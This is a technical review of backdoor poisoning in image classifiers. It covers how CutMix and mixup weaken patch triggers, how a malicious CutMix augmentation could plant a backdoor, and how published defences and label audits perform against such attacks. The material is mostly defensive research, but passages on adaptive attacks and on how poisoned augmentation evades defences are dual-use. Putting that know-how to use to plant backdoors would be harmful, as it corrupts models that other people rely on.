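Ordinary CutMix can weaken a backdoor that someone else has planted in the dataset. In the best-known tests, it cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 36% and also made the model more accurate on clean images. Partly because of these tests, CutMix now counts as a standard defence. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a toolbox of attacks and defences, includes it among the methods that suppress poison during training. But every poisoned image in those tests had a correct label, and a small study that tried both correct and false labels found that CutMix was much less effective against poisoned images with false labels.

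### Patches on correctly labelled images

The tests come from Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They picked a CIFAR-10 class at random as the target class, added a 4×4 patch to its training images and left the labels alone. After training a ResNet-18 from scratch, they put the patch on test images from another class and counted how often the network assigned them to the target class. In one version they patched all 5,000 images of the target class, which is a tenth of the training set. In the other they patched only 500. (One sentence in the paper puts the patches on the other class, but the results table and the rest of the description contradict it.)

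Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs per figure instead of four. All eight authors of the first paper also wrote the second, together with one new colleague, so this is a larger repetition and not an independent check. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Augmentation | Whole class patched, 2020 | Whole class patched, 2021 | A tenth patched, 2020 | A tenth patched, 2021 |
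|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

Neither paper explains why CutMix did so much better the second time. An average over four runs is not very reliable, especially if some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others.

Clean accuracy helps to explain the result. In the first paper, it was 85% without mixing when the whole target class was patched, compared with 94% when only a tenth of the class was patched. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the network had apparently learned to recognise that class by its patch and missed nearly all of its unpatched images. Mixup left accuracy at 85%, but CutMix raised it to 94%, so the network must have learned what the class looks like without the patch.

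The follow-up also covers two subtler backdoors. The first is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, whose success rate fell from 65% to 15% with CutMix and to 25% with mixup. The second, a hidden-trigger attack, optimises the training images so that a patch added at test time works better. CutMix reduced its success rate from 60% to 10%, and mixup reduced it to 20%.

### How often the box hits the trigger

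Given the geometry, CutMix cuts up the trigger too rarely for this to explain the result, although Borgnia and colleagues suggest this explanation because CutMix replaces random parts of images and may therefore cut patches apart.

If a 32×32 image has a 4×4 trigger in its top left corner, a 16×16 CutMix box whose centre is chosen uniformly at random overlaps the trigger with probability 9/64 and covers it completely with probability 4/64. The box reaches 8 pixels to each side of its centre, so it overlaps the trigger's columns if the centre is within 12 pixels of the left edge (probability 12/32 = 3/8) and covers all four columns if the centre is within 8 pixels (probability 8/32 = 1/4). The same probabilities apply independently to the rows, which gives 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64 for any overlap and 1/4 × 1/4 = 4/64 for complete coverage.

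A trigger in the middle of the image is easier to hit because the box can reach it from every side. The corresponding probabilities are 5/8 and 3/8 in each direction.

| Position of the trigger | Untouched | Partly cut | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 55 of 64 placements (86%) | 5 (8%) | 4 (6%) |
| Centre | 39 of 64 placements (61%) | 16 (25%) | 9 (14%) |
| Random | 69% | 18% | 13% |

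(Rounding to whole pixels changes these figures slightly.)

The last row is closest to the experiments, because the appendix to *DP-InstaHide* specifies a random patch location for each image. CutMix also varies the size of the box. Averaged over the standard range of sizes, CutMix leaves a randomly placed trigger intact slightly more than half the time. The share in the experiments was probably higher, because the follow-up turned CutMix on only at random, and an unmixed image keeps its whole trigger.

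When the whole class was patched, CutMix left well over 2,000 triggers intact in each epoch, and the attack succeeded 36% of the time. Without mixing, 500 intact triggers produced a 57% success rate, even though the network also had 4,500 unpatched images of the target class to learn from. If CutMix worked only by destroying triggers, the attack should have succeeded more often with CutMix, since more triggers were left intact.

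### The target class without its trigger

CutMix also shows the network the target class without the trigger, which probably matters more. In each mixed batch, every image serves once as the first image and once as the partner, which contributes only the rectangle inside the box. If the box misses the trigger, the pasted piece shows part of the target class without it, and the label still gives that class some weight.

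For the corner trigger, the two roles mirror each other:

| Role of the poisoned image | Whole trigger visible | Part of it | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 55 of 64 | 5 | 4 |
| Partner | 4 of 64 | 5 | 55 |

Across both roles, 59 of 128 appearances include the whole trigger and 59 include none of it. These two numbers are equal for any trigger position and any box size, because whatever the box removes from one mixture it adds to another. (This ignores pairs in which both images carry a trigger.)

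When an attack patches every image in the target class, a network trained without CutMix never sees that class without a patch, so it has no reason to learn anything else about it. With CutMix, the network has to recognise the class from patch-free pieces almost half the time. In the follow-up, Borgnia and colleagues similarly explain that CutMix often produces patch-free mixtures, so the network does not rely solely on the patch.

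CutMix also pastes some triggers into other images, where they get only a small share of the target label. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the box carries a corner trigger from a bird picture into a horse picture. The box covers at most a quarter of the image, so the new image has an intact trigger but a label that is at least 75% "horse". This weakens the link between the trigger and "bird", although the box carries over an intact corner trigger in only 4 of 64 placements.

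Mixup blends the entire poisoned image into another one, so its bird and trigger patch always appear together and fade by the same amount. The patch therefore still reliably indicates the share of "bird" in the label. That fits the results, in which mixup had no effect when the whole class was patched and helped somewhat when most of the class was clean.

### What theory predicts

*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) analyses mathematically what CutMix makes a network learn. (A different Yun led the invention of CutMix.) The paper does not study backdoors, but its result is relevant to how much influence a small patch can have.

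In their model, each image is a row of patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, such as a cat's face or tail. Another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak background noise. Some features are common, some rare and some extremely rare. A small two-layer network scores each patch for or against each of two classes and adds up the scores.

In ordinary training, the network learns the common features quickly. It fits images with rarer features by memorising their strong noise instead, which leaves little error to correct. Cutout sometimes removes the noisy patch, so the network also learns rarer features. Oh and Yun proved that a network trained with CutMix learns all the features.

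If the network has to guess whenever it has not learned an image's feature, its test accuracy is about

1 − ½ × (share of images with unlearned features)

In the paper's numerical example, 80% of images had a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one. The formula gives about 90% for ordinary training, 97.5% for cutout and almost 100% for CutMix.

CutMix sets the label of a mixed image according to the proportion of patches from each source. A network that adds up patch scores can match that proportion for every possible cut only if each patch counts equally. Oh and Yun proved that, at the lowest possible loss, every patch of every training image in a class contributes the same amount, whether it contains a common feature, a rare one or noise.

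A 4×4 trigger covers one sixty-fourth of a CIFAR-10 image, so it could not outweigh the rest of the image if every part counted equally. In the theory, CutMix training learns even extremely rare features, and a patch on 1% of the training images may well be one of them. The theory therefore predicts that the network will still learn the trigger along with the other features, but that the trigger will lose its dominance.

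Real networks do not simply add up patches, and the remaining success rates of 7% to 36% suggest that the trigger kept far more than a sixty-fourth of the influence. The proof is limited to two classes, a two-neuron network, and correctly labeled data, so it does not cover dirty-label attacks.

### The same patch with false labels

Gao (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack Via Prerequisite Transformation*, tested CutMix against a clean-label and a dirty-label attack. In both, 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images (5%) carried a patch in the bottom right corner, and the target class was "bird". In the clean-label attack, all 2,500 images were birds. For the dirty-label attack, Gao took 250 images from each of the ten classes and labelled them all "bird", so 2,250 labels were false.

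| Augmentation | Success, clean labels | Success, false labels | Clean accuracy, clean labels | Clean accuracy, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 81.6% | 95.7% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Mixup | 67.0% | 90.6% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| CutMix | 41.6% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 86.3% |

CutMix halved the success rate of the clean-label attack but reduced that of the dirty-label attack by only about 12 points. Even that reduction may overstate the protection, because the dirty-label attack succeeded 91.4% of the time against the model from the epoch with the best clean accuracy, which a user would probably keep.

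This single-author preprint does not give the number of runs. Training seems to have lasted only about 30 epochs, and accuracy was well below the 94% to 95% that Borgnia and colleagues reached with CutMix. Oh and Yun's analysis suggests that the benefits of CutMix for the rarest features appear late in training, so longer training might have helped. But the dirty-label attack's success rate in Gao's training rose after the first few epochs and then stayed high.

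The way the defence works would explain the difference between clean and false labels, though nobody has tested this directly. When CutMix pastes a patch-free piece of a correctly labelled bird into another picture, the network gets a real bird to learn from. If the poisoned image is a cat labelled "bird", the patch-free piece shows only cat. The network cannot learn birds from it, and thousands of correctly labelled cats contradict its label. When a 16×16 box is pasted into the poisoned image and the trigger survives, the label stays at least 75% "bird" although the picture may contain no bird. The trigger is then the only good explanation for the label, so training still favours learning it.

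*The Victim and The Beneficiary*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, appears to show the opposite, but it tested CutMix as one part of a larger system. The system first trains a sacrificial network to pick out suspicious images, then trains a second network mainly on the others and later gives the suspicious images new labels. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned using false labels, the BadNets attack succeeded 0.40% of the time against the system with CutMix, and a blended trigger succeeded 1.07% of the time. The filtering alone had already cut BadNets from 100% to 10.01%. It had little effect on the blended trigger, which still succeeded 76.70% of the time, so something later in the system stopped that attack. That could have been CutMix, the relabelling or both.

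Two stealthier attacks still succeeded 53.23% of the time against the system with CutMix. The table lists the same success rate and clean accuracy for both attacks, so one column may be a copying error. Zhu and colleagues also object that pasting can carry a complete trigger into a clean image. They therefore designed a method that blends the most influential region of one image with the same region of another instead of replacing it.

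### Poisoning without a trigger

CutMix was less effective against Witches' Brew, an attack that plants no trigger. The attacker picks one test image and faintly changes 1% of the training images, keeping their labels correct, so that the trained network will misclassify the chosen image. Like malicious AugMix, the attack alters images so that their gradient imitates the one the attacker wants.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows which augmentation the victim uses and prepares the poison on a network trained with it:

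| Augmentation | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |

Each success rate is the share of 20 runs that succeeded, so the difference between 90% and 75% is three runs, which could easily be chance.

Oddly, the attacker who knew about CutMix did worse than the one who did not. Borgnia and colleagues reason that an attacker cannot know in advance where the cut will fall, whereas mixup leaves the whole alteration in every mixture. That may explain why adapting to CutMix did not help. But an attacker who knows about CutMix can still use the ordinary attack, so the protection should be judged by that attack's 75% success rate, not the adapted attack's 60%.

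CutMix was clearly better than mixup against patches, but mixup worked better against the ordinary version of Witches' Brew. This is perhaps because the attack's faint changes cover the whole image, so any piece that CutMix pastes still contains some of them.

Replacing pixels without changing the label can also weaken a backdoor. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) tested cutout and mixup for repairing networks that already had a backdoor. Cutout with a 3×3 square reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 28.17%, and mixup reduced it to 68.22%. The success rate of the Trojan attack was 50.22% after cutout and 96.20% after mixup. A 3×3 square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-sized image and would seldom hit the trigger, so some of the reduction probably came from the additional training. The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when its effect on an image resembles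 the trigger.

### Training with few labels or none

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images, and the user later adds a simple classifier trained on a small labelled set. An attacker can still plant a backdoor by pasting a trigger onto unlabelled images of the target class, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. As in the tests of Borgnia and colleagues, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that show the target class.

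In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) used i-CutMix, a version of CutMix that needs no class labels. They trained on about 127,000 images in 100 classes, with half or all of one class poisoned. The trigger was a 50×50 patch covering about 5% of the image. They found that i-CutMix weakened the attack and made the model more accurate, but did not entirely remove the backdoor.

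It also did not reveal which images were poisoned. To find them, Tejankar and colleagues used a separate method, in which a backdoored network is used to search for patches that behave like triggers. They trained that network without i-CutMix because i-CutMix weakens the backdoor, which makes the poison harder to find. A user who always trains with CutMix may therefore be safer from such an attack but less likely to discover it.

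*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for one target class, "rottweiler". Without a defence, the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time when half the class was poisoned and 70.9% when all of it was. With i-CutMix alone, the success rate was low in both cases. Combining i-CutMix with a filter that removed poisoned images produced the most accurate models.

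In semi-supervised learning, a small part of the dataset has trustworthy labels and the network predicts the rest. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, studied an attack called Mosaic, which spreads a repeating pattern over the whole image and needs to poison only 0.2% of the dataset. They tested each of the three parts of their defence separately, and the mixing step alone reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 26.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.8% to 53.8% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

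This step is a form of mixup, not CutMix. It leaves the trigger intact and works by diluting the label. It blends each unlabelled image with a trustworthy labelled one, which always gets the larger share. If a mixture is 30% poisoned bird and 70% clean horse, the network trains on the bird's trigger with a label that is mostly "horse". Over many mixtures, the trigger appears with every class. Wang and colleagues suggest that this worked less well on CIFAR-100 because, with so many classes, the trigger still appeared far more often with the target class than with any other.

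Ordinary mixup has no such rule, so the poisoned image has the larger share about half the time. That may be one reason this mixing helped so much more than the mixup Borgnia and colleagues tested. But most victims of poisoning don't know which images to trust.

### Triggers of mixed strength

Mixing also changes how strong a trigger looks during training, which could hurt or help an attacker. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that a backdoor trained with one unvarying trigger can fail when the trigger in a test image differs from the one used in training. A defender can exploit this by transforming images before the model classifies them.

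A backdoor is less sensitive to changes in its trigger when the network is trained on several versions of that trigger. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with triggers of different opacity, then varied the opacity at test time. For attacks that used a single opacity in training, the worst-case success rate across test opacities was at most 10.61%. Training on both fully opaque triggers and triggers at 10% opacity raised the worst-case rate to 92.77%.

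Mixup fades the trigger by a different amount in each mixture, so it may inadvertently train a network in a similar way. The comparison is inexact because mixup also reduces the target label's weight as it fades the trigger. CutMix sometimes leaves only part of a trigger, but it does not fade it. No published experiment shows whether training on these fragments makes a backdoor more robust.

The finding is also relevant to the CutMix trigger, whose strength presumably depends on the size of the pasted box. A backdoor trained with boxes of one size might not respond to other sizes, but one trained with the usual random sizes might respond to many. Anyone checking a model for a CutMix trigger should therefore try several box sizes.

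### Why an altered CutMix function gives no protection

These defences all work only if the attacker does not control the mixing function. Ordinary CutMix weakens a patch trigger because it shows the model the target class without the patch and reduces the weight of the target label when it pastes the patch into another image. An altered function does not weaken its own trigger in these ways, because every mixture contains the trigger and gets the full target label. The false labels also make this a dirty-label attack, and even ordinary CutMix did poorly against such attacks in Gao's test.

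Rance and colleagues expect the defence of Borgnia and colleagues to work less well against malicious augmentation, because later transformations would not remove the malicious one, but they did not test this. Their expectation seems right for a trigger such as rotation. If malicious code rotates a picture of a cat and labels it "aeroplane", ordinary CutMix may then cut the picture up, but each piece of the cat will still be rotated.

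The prediction is less certain for the CutMix trigger, because a second, ordinary CutMix function would produce many mixed images with correct labels. Suppose the altered function falsifies 10% of images and the ordinary function then mixes half of the batches. The falsified images in the unmixed half stay unchanged and make up 5% of all training images. In the mixed half, 81% of mixtures combine two images that were not falsified, so these correctly labelled mixtures make up 40.5% of all training images. Only about 11% of the images with a single pasted rectangle would then have the false label.

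By the earlier calculation, the network would give the attacker's answer for a picture that is three-quarters cat and one-quarter dog only if that share exceeded about 43%. The backdoor should therefore fail, provided nothing else distinguishes the falsified mixtures. Nobody has tried this, and a training program would not normally run CutMix twice. If its only CutMix function is the altered one, the user has no source of correctly labelled mixtures.

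## Tests of backdoor defences when the augmentation is malicious

Rance and colleagues tested three published defences against one of their augmentation backdoors, which uses rotation as the trigger. The altered function rotated 10% of CIFAR-10 training images and gave them the target label. Two of the defences had no effect, while the third reduced the attack success rate to about the level of a network without a backdoor. No test shows how well these defences work against a CutMix trigger.

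The table compares these results with CIFAR-10 tests by the defences' inventors, who used a patch on images in the stored dataset as the trigger.

| Defence | Success of patch trigger in stored dataset | Success of rotation trigger in augmentation code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% to 100% | 100% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 3.04% | 100% |
| I-BAU | 12.30% | 100% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 4.77% | 9.11% |

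### Isolating poisoned images and unlearning them

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, start from the observation that networks learn triggers much faster than they learn real objects. The loss on poisoned images therefore drops within the first few epochs. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, their method widens this gap: whenever the loss on an image falls below 0.5, the training step pushes it back up. Poisoned images tend to escape this floor because their loss falls so quickly. The defender then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and spends the remaining epochs minimising

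(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the isolated images' labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Isolating only 1% of the images reduced the attack success rate to 4.98%, even when half the dataset carried a patch trigger.

The method assumes that the attacker prepared the poisoned examples in advance and put them in the dataset. Rance and colleagues argue that it fails against malicious augmentation because no specific subset of the data contains the backdoor.

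Suppose a defender isolates 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and all of them carry the trigger when the defender ranks them. If they come from 5,000 poisoned images in the stored dataset, all 500 will carry the trigger in every later epoch, as will 4,500 of the other images. If augmentation code instead adds the trigger to a random 10% of images each epoch, only about 50 of the isolated images will carry it in the next epoch, compared with about 4,950 of the others. The network will also unlearn the correct labels of the remaining 450 or so isolated images.

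This calculation assumes the defender isolates stored images. A defender who instead saved the augmented copies with their false labels would have a fixed set of poisoned examples to unlearn. The method might then work, but Rance and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Unlearning with a trusted clean set

I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, repairs a finished model using a small set of clean images, usually 5,000 in their tests. It solves

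min over θ, max over δ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where θ is the model's weights, L is the loss and C limits the size of δ. The inner step looks for a single change δ that increases the loss as much as possible when added to every clean image. This change stands in for the unknown trigger. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite δ. Each adjustment also accounts for how the most harmful δ would shift as the weights change.

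According to Rance and colleagues, I-BAU fails because the malicious augmentation function contaminates the clean set used for the repair. Out of 5,000 trusted images, about 500 would come out rotated and labelled "aeroplane", so the repair would teach the model the backdoor again. They expect I-BAU to work only if the defender keeps the clean images away from that function, which requires already suspecting it.

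The form of the trigger might also have contributed to the failure. I-BAU looks for one pattern to add to all images, and rotation does not add a pattern. I-BAU can work against a trigger that is not additive, since Zeng and colleagues used it to reduce the success rate of a warping trigger from 99.62% to 10.80%. But a 45-degree rotation changes an image far more than a faint warp does. Repeating the test with honest augmentation would show which explanation is right, but Rance and colleagues do not report one.

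### Training a student to match a repaired teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* starts by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on a small clean set, which weakens the backdoor. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model becomes the student. The student then trains on the same clean images, with an extra loss term that penalises differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. In the main experiments, its value at each position is the sum of the squared outputs of all the layer's channels. Matching the teacher's maps is meant to make the student respond less strongly to the trigger.

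With 5% of the training data as the clean set, this defence reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 37.36%.

Rance and colleagues say that this defence works against their attack but do not explain why. The result is puzzling because their objection to I-BAU should also apply here. Both methods depend on a clean set that the malicious function could contaminate. The defence may have worked because the published procedure uses its own crops, flips and cutout during fine-tuning. If Rance and colleagues followed it exactly, the clean images may never have passed through the malicious function. The difference between the two results might then be due more to the augmentation code than to the defences.

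Alternatively, the defence may have badly damaged the model. A network that guesses at random among ten classes will also choose the target class about 10% of the time. When Zeng and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation on CIFAR-10 models with single triggers, clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 43% and 79%. On traffic signs, it fell as low as 10%. They blame the preprocessing, since flipping a traffic sign can change its meaning. Rance and colleagues give no clean accuracy after any of the defences, so the 9.11% is not evidence that the repaired model was still useful.

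### Cleaning a model with independent code

Any cleaning step should use augmentation code from an independent source, or no augmentation at all. Collecting new images will not help if they pass through the malicious function. A defender who trusts the stored dataset can more simply retrain from scratch with different code, because the model would not learn the backdoor from that data without the malicious function. Cleaning makes more sense when retraining is too expensive or the original data is no longer available.

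The right augmentation might also help to remove the backdoor. Wu and colleagues tested random rotation as a defence against rotation triggers planted through the dataset. In one test, the trigger was a stop sign turned by 45 degrees:

| Random rotation during training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79.01% |
| Up to 15° either way | 85.92% |
| Up to 30° either way | 72.59% |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.00% |

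Honest rotation gives the network correctly labelled examples of rotated signs, but in this test it worked only when its range included the attacker's angle. Even then, the backdoor may survive at other angles. In a test with a 30-degree trigger, the attack succeeded at least half the time at angles of 25–45 degrees without honest rotation. Adding honest rotation of up to 45 degrees moved that range to 65–80 degrees.

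By analogy, fine-tuning with benign CutMix might remove a CutMix trigger, especially with a wide range of box sizes, but no published work has tested this.

### What to expect for a CutMix trigger

If Rance and colleagues are right about why the first two defences failed, both should also fail against altered CutMix. Their explanations depend on how the poison reaches the model, which is the same for rotation and CutMix backdoors. The success of Neural Attention Distillation is less likely to extend to altered CutMix, because it may depend on the trigger.

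The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' tests of the composite attack, which used stitched aeroplane-car pictures. The poisoned pictures were in the dataset, as Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes. The attack succeeded 29.81% of the time after Anti-Backdoor Learning, the highest rate among ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and 33.11% of the time after Neural Attention Distillation. Mixed images may therefore be difficult for these defences even when the augmentation isn't malicious. But a CutMix backdoor may depend mostly on the edges of the box, which could be easier to unlearn than a combination of objects.

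Some other defences examine only the trained model or its inputs. They work the same way whether the poison came from the dataset or from code, as long as their clean reference images do not pass through the malicious function. Their success depends on how the network represents the trigger.

### Blending test images

STRIP checks images as they arrive at a model in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with many randomly chosen clean ones, typically 100, and compare the predictions. Blending an ordinary cat with a ship, a horse and a truck should produce varied answers. If the cat carries a strong trigger, the model will keep predicting the target class. The score is the average entropy of the predictions:

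H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for blend n. A low score means the model consistently gives confident answers, which is suspicious. The defender sets the threshold using clean images. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that wrongly rejected 0.5% of clean images caught every triggered image in tests of two patterns.

STRIP did badly against rotation. With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean images, Wu and colleagues found that it caught between 0% and 10.47% of rotated ones. Rejecting 10% of images at random would have worked about as well. Blending a tilted sign with an upright one probably obscures the angle that the network learned to detect.

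It is unclear whether STRIP would detect the CutMix backdoor. STRIP is designed for triggers that work regardless of the image, and this trigger works with almost any pair of images. The edges of the pasted box would also remain visible after blending. However, they would be fainter and might not activate the backdoor, because the network was trained only on fully opaque boxes. Earlier experiments on trigger opacity suggest that this is a real risk for the defence.

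The network might also treat STRIP's own blends as mixed images. Clean images would then get consistent predictions of the target class, so their scores would be low too. STRIP could no longer separate clean from triggered images, but a careful defender might notice the unusually low scores while setting the threshold.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches a finished model for a pattern that would activate a backdoor. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse (2019), looks for one mask and one pattern that make the model classify clean images from other classes as a suspected target class, as Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) explain in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The mask and pattern correspond to M and t in the earlier formula for patch triggers, and the search keeps the altered area small. Neural Cleanse repeats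 this for every class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small alteration.

Neural Cleanse suits triggers such as a sticker in a fixed place, but CutMix has no fixed pattern, and its box varies in size and position. Rotation has no pasted pattern either, and Neural Cleanse missed it in all four tests by Wu and colleagues. The highest anomaly score was 1.03, below the alarm threshold of 2.

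Still, the search does not have to recover the attacker's trigger, because any small pattern that activates the backdoor will do. The scanner ABS found a straight line that activated one composite backdoor, and a search might similarly find that the outline of a box activates a CutMix backdoor. For a 16-by-16-pixel box in a CIFAR-10 image, a one-pixel outline covers 60 of the 1,024 pixels, or about 6%. That may be small enough to stand out, so a CutMix trigger could be detected even though it has no fixed pattern.

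### A newer detector

Many detectors score each class and look for an outlier. Some classes score highly without a backdoor because their ordinary features are distinctive. Yang and colleagues propose Class Subspace Orthogonalization, which reduces this problem by adding a penalty when the search uses features that the class normally has. Whatever still produces a high score is more likely to be a trigger. The method can be added to existing detectors and needs only about ten clean images per class.

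It worked best with a detector called MMBD, which looks for an input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the next highest. MMBD does not assume any particular kind of trigger, which could be an advantage against CutMix. On CIFAR-10, the combination gave false alarms in only 4% of runs on clean models. The next table shows how often it detected a backdoor and identified the correct target class when images from every other class were mapped to that target:

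| Trigger | MMBD alone | With Class Subspace Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82% | 92% |
| Blended pattern | 98% | 100% |
| Warp | 90% | 88% |
| Input-specific pattern | 76% | 84% |
| Label-consistent attack | 30% | 76% |

These were difficult tests, because Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rates that still produced an effective backdoor. They tested thirteen attacks, including single-pixel triggers, chessboard patterns and reflections, but not rotation or CutMix.

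In one additional test, the trigger was made to resemble the target class, "dog", by blending a random 8×8 crop of a 16×16 picture of a dog's face into each poisoned image. The detector still found the backdoor in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the strength of the blend. This trigger resembles a CutMix trigger whose partner images come from the target class, but it varied much less than a CutMix trigger would because all the crops were the same size and came from one picture.

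## Whether mixed labels are harder to audit

Rance and colleagues claim that label checks work less well against altered CutMix because ordinary CutMix also changes labels, but they did not run an audit to test this. Their argument holds for a person who looks at labels without knowing which images the code combined, but it mostly fails for a program that has this information, because the area rule allows only one correct label for each mixed image.

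### What a changed label proves

With rotation, one changed label is enough to show that something is wrong. Suppose the function rotates 10% of CIFAR-10 images and labels them all "aeroplane". About 9% of labels change, because a tenth of the rotated images were already labelled "aeroplane". An auditor who compares 49 random labels with the originals has a 99% chance of finding at least one changed label.

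The same comparison is useless for CutMix. With ten equally common classes and random partners, the two images belong to different classes 90% of the time, so CutMix changes about 115 of the 128 labels in a batch even without tampering. Unexpected weight on aeroplane (class 0) isn't evidence of tampering either, because at least one of the two images is an aeroplane in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs, and the correct labels for those pairs give class 0 some weight.

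That is the best case for the claim, and it assumes an auditor who checks only whether labels changed or include class 0 (aeroplane). The size of the weight on that class is much stronger evidence of tampering. Unaltered CutMix gives a mixture the full label "aeroplane" only if both images are aeroplanes, which happens in 1% of pairs. The altered function in the experiment gave that label to every mixture.

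It also did no honest mixing, so none of its labels were split between classes. A user who installed it as CutMix would expect about 115 split labels in a batch of 128 and find none. Printing one batch of labels would usually expose it. (An honest batch can occasionally look like this too. In PyTorch's code, the box rounds down to nothing in about 0.4% of batches of 32-pixel images, so it is worth printing a second batch.)

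Of course, someone has to print the labels, but that is just as true of rotation.

### Recomputing the label

An honest CutMix label depends only on the two source labels and the box. If the trimmed box runs from x₁ to x₂ across the image and from y₁ to y₂ down it, then

λ = 1 − (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) / (WH)

and the expected label is λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B, as before.

A program can calculate this for every example and compare it with the label that the function returned. A convenient measure of the difference is

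D = ½ Σ |returned weight − expected weight|

where the sum runs over all classes. D is the share of the label's weight that is on the wrong class, so 0 is a correct label and 1 is a completely wrong one.

In the earlier example, a 12-by-16-pixel piece of a dog image covered part of a cat image. The expected label is 0.8125 cat and 0.1875 dog. If the function returns 1.0 aeroplane, D is 1.

The next table shows the check applied to both published versions of the attack, in which the partner image came either from class 0 or from another class.

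| Partner | First image | Honest weight for class 0 | Altered weight | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Another class | 1 − λ | 1 | λ |
| Class 0 | Class 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Another class | Another class | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another class | Class 0 | λ | 1 | 1 − λ |

When the partner comes from class 0, that class belongs in the label but gets too much weight. With standard box sizes, λ averages about 68%, so the function typically misplaces about two thirds of the weight. The label is correct only when the first image is also from class 0, which happens about one time in ten.

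When neither image comes from class 0, that class can't appear in a correct label. The program can therefore identify a returned label containing class 0 as wrong from the two source labels alone, without knowing the box.

These errors are far larger than rounding could cause. If the program's height for a 16-pixel-wide box were off by one row, the expected weights would shift by only 1.6 percentage points.

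If the function alters 10% of examples, the program needs to check 49 random ones for a 99% chance of catching the version with class-0 partners, the same number as for rotation. It needs only 44 for the other version, where every altered label is wrong, and it can easily check more in either case.

### Where the program gets the box and the partner

The source labels are in the stored dataset. The partner image and the box are harder to obtain because the augmentation function usually selects them itself. The function could log them, but a log produced by the code under suspicion is weak evidence.

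CutMix copies pixels without changing them, so the images contain most of this information. The program saves each batch just before and after mixing. The box is the region where an output differs from its first image, and the partner is the image in the batch that matches the output inside that region. Finding the partner takes at most 127 comparisons per image in a batch of 128.

According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._augment*, CutMix always pairs each image with the previous one in the batch, although this could change.

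This method works less well on handwritten digits. Black background pasted onto black background is invisible, so the recovered box may be too small, and the program could then calculate only a range of possible labels. The problem should be rare with photographs, which seldom match pixel for pixel.

Comparing a mixed image's pixels with those of its two sources also covers attacks that leave labels unchanged. Every pixel in a correct CutMix image equals the pixel at the same position in one of the sources. An augmentation function that also warped the images, as Flareon does, would fail this test even if all its labels were correct.

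Some augmentation code wraps the whole dataset and loads, crops and mixes the images in a single function, so there is no unmixed batch to save. A user can instead run such code on artificial images, each filled with one colour and carrying its own label. Cropping or flipping a plain red image leaves it plain red, so the fraction of red pixels in the output is that image's share of the mix. This test shows only how the code treats artificial images, so it should supplement checks on real training batches where those are possible.

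### Checking the totals

The user can also run a cruder check by adding up each class's label weight over an epoch and comparing the totals with the class counts in the stored dataset. This doesn't require the boxes or partner images.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so class 0 should receive about 0.10 of all label weight. If the function gives a random 10% of examples the full label of class 0, the share rises to

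0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

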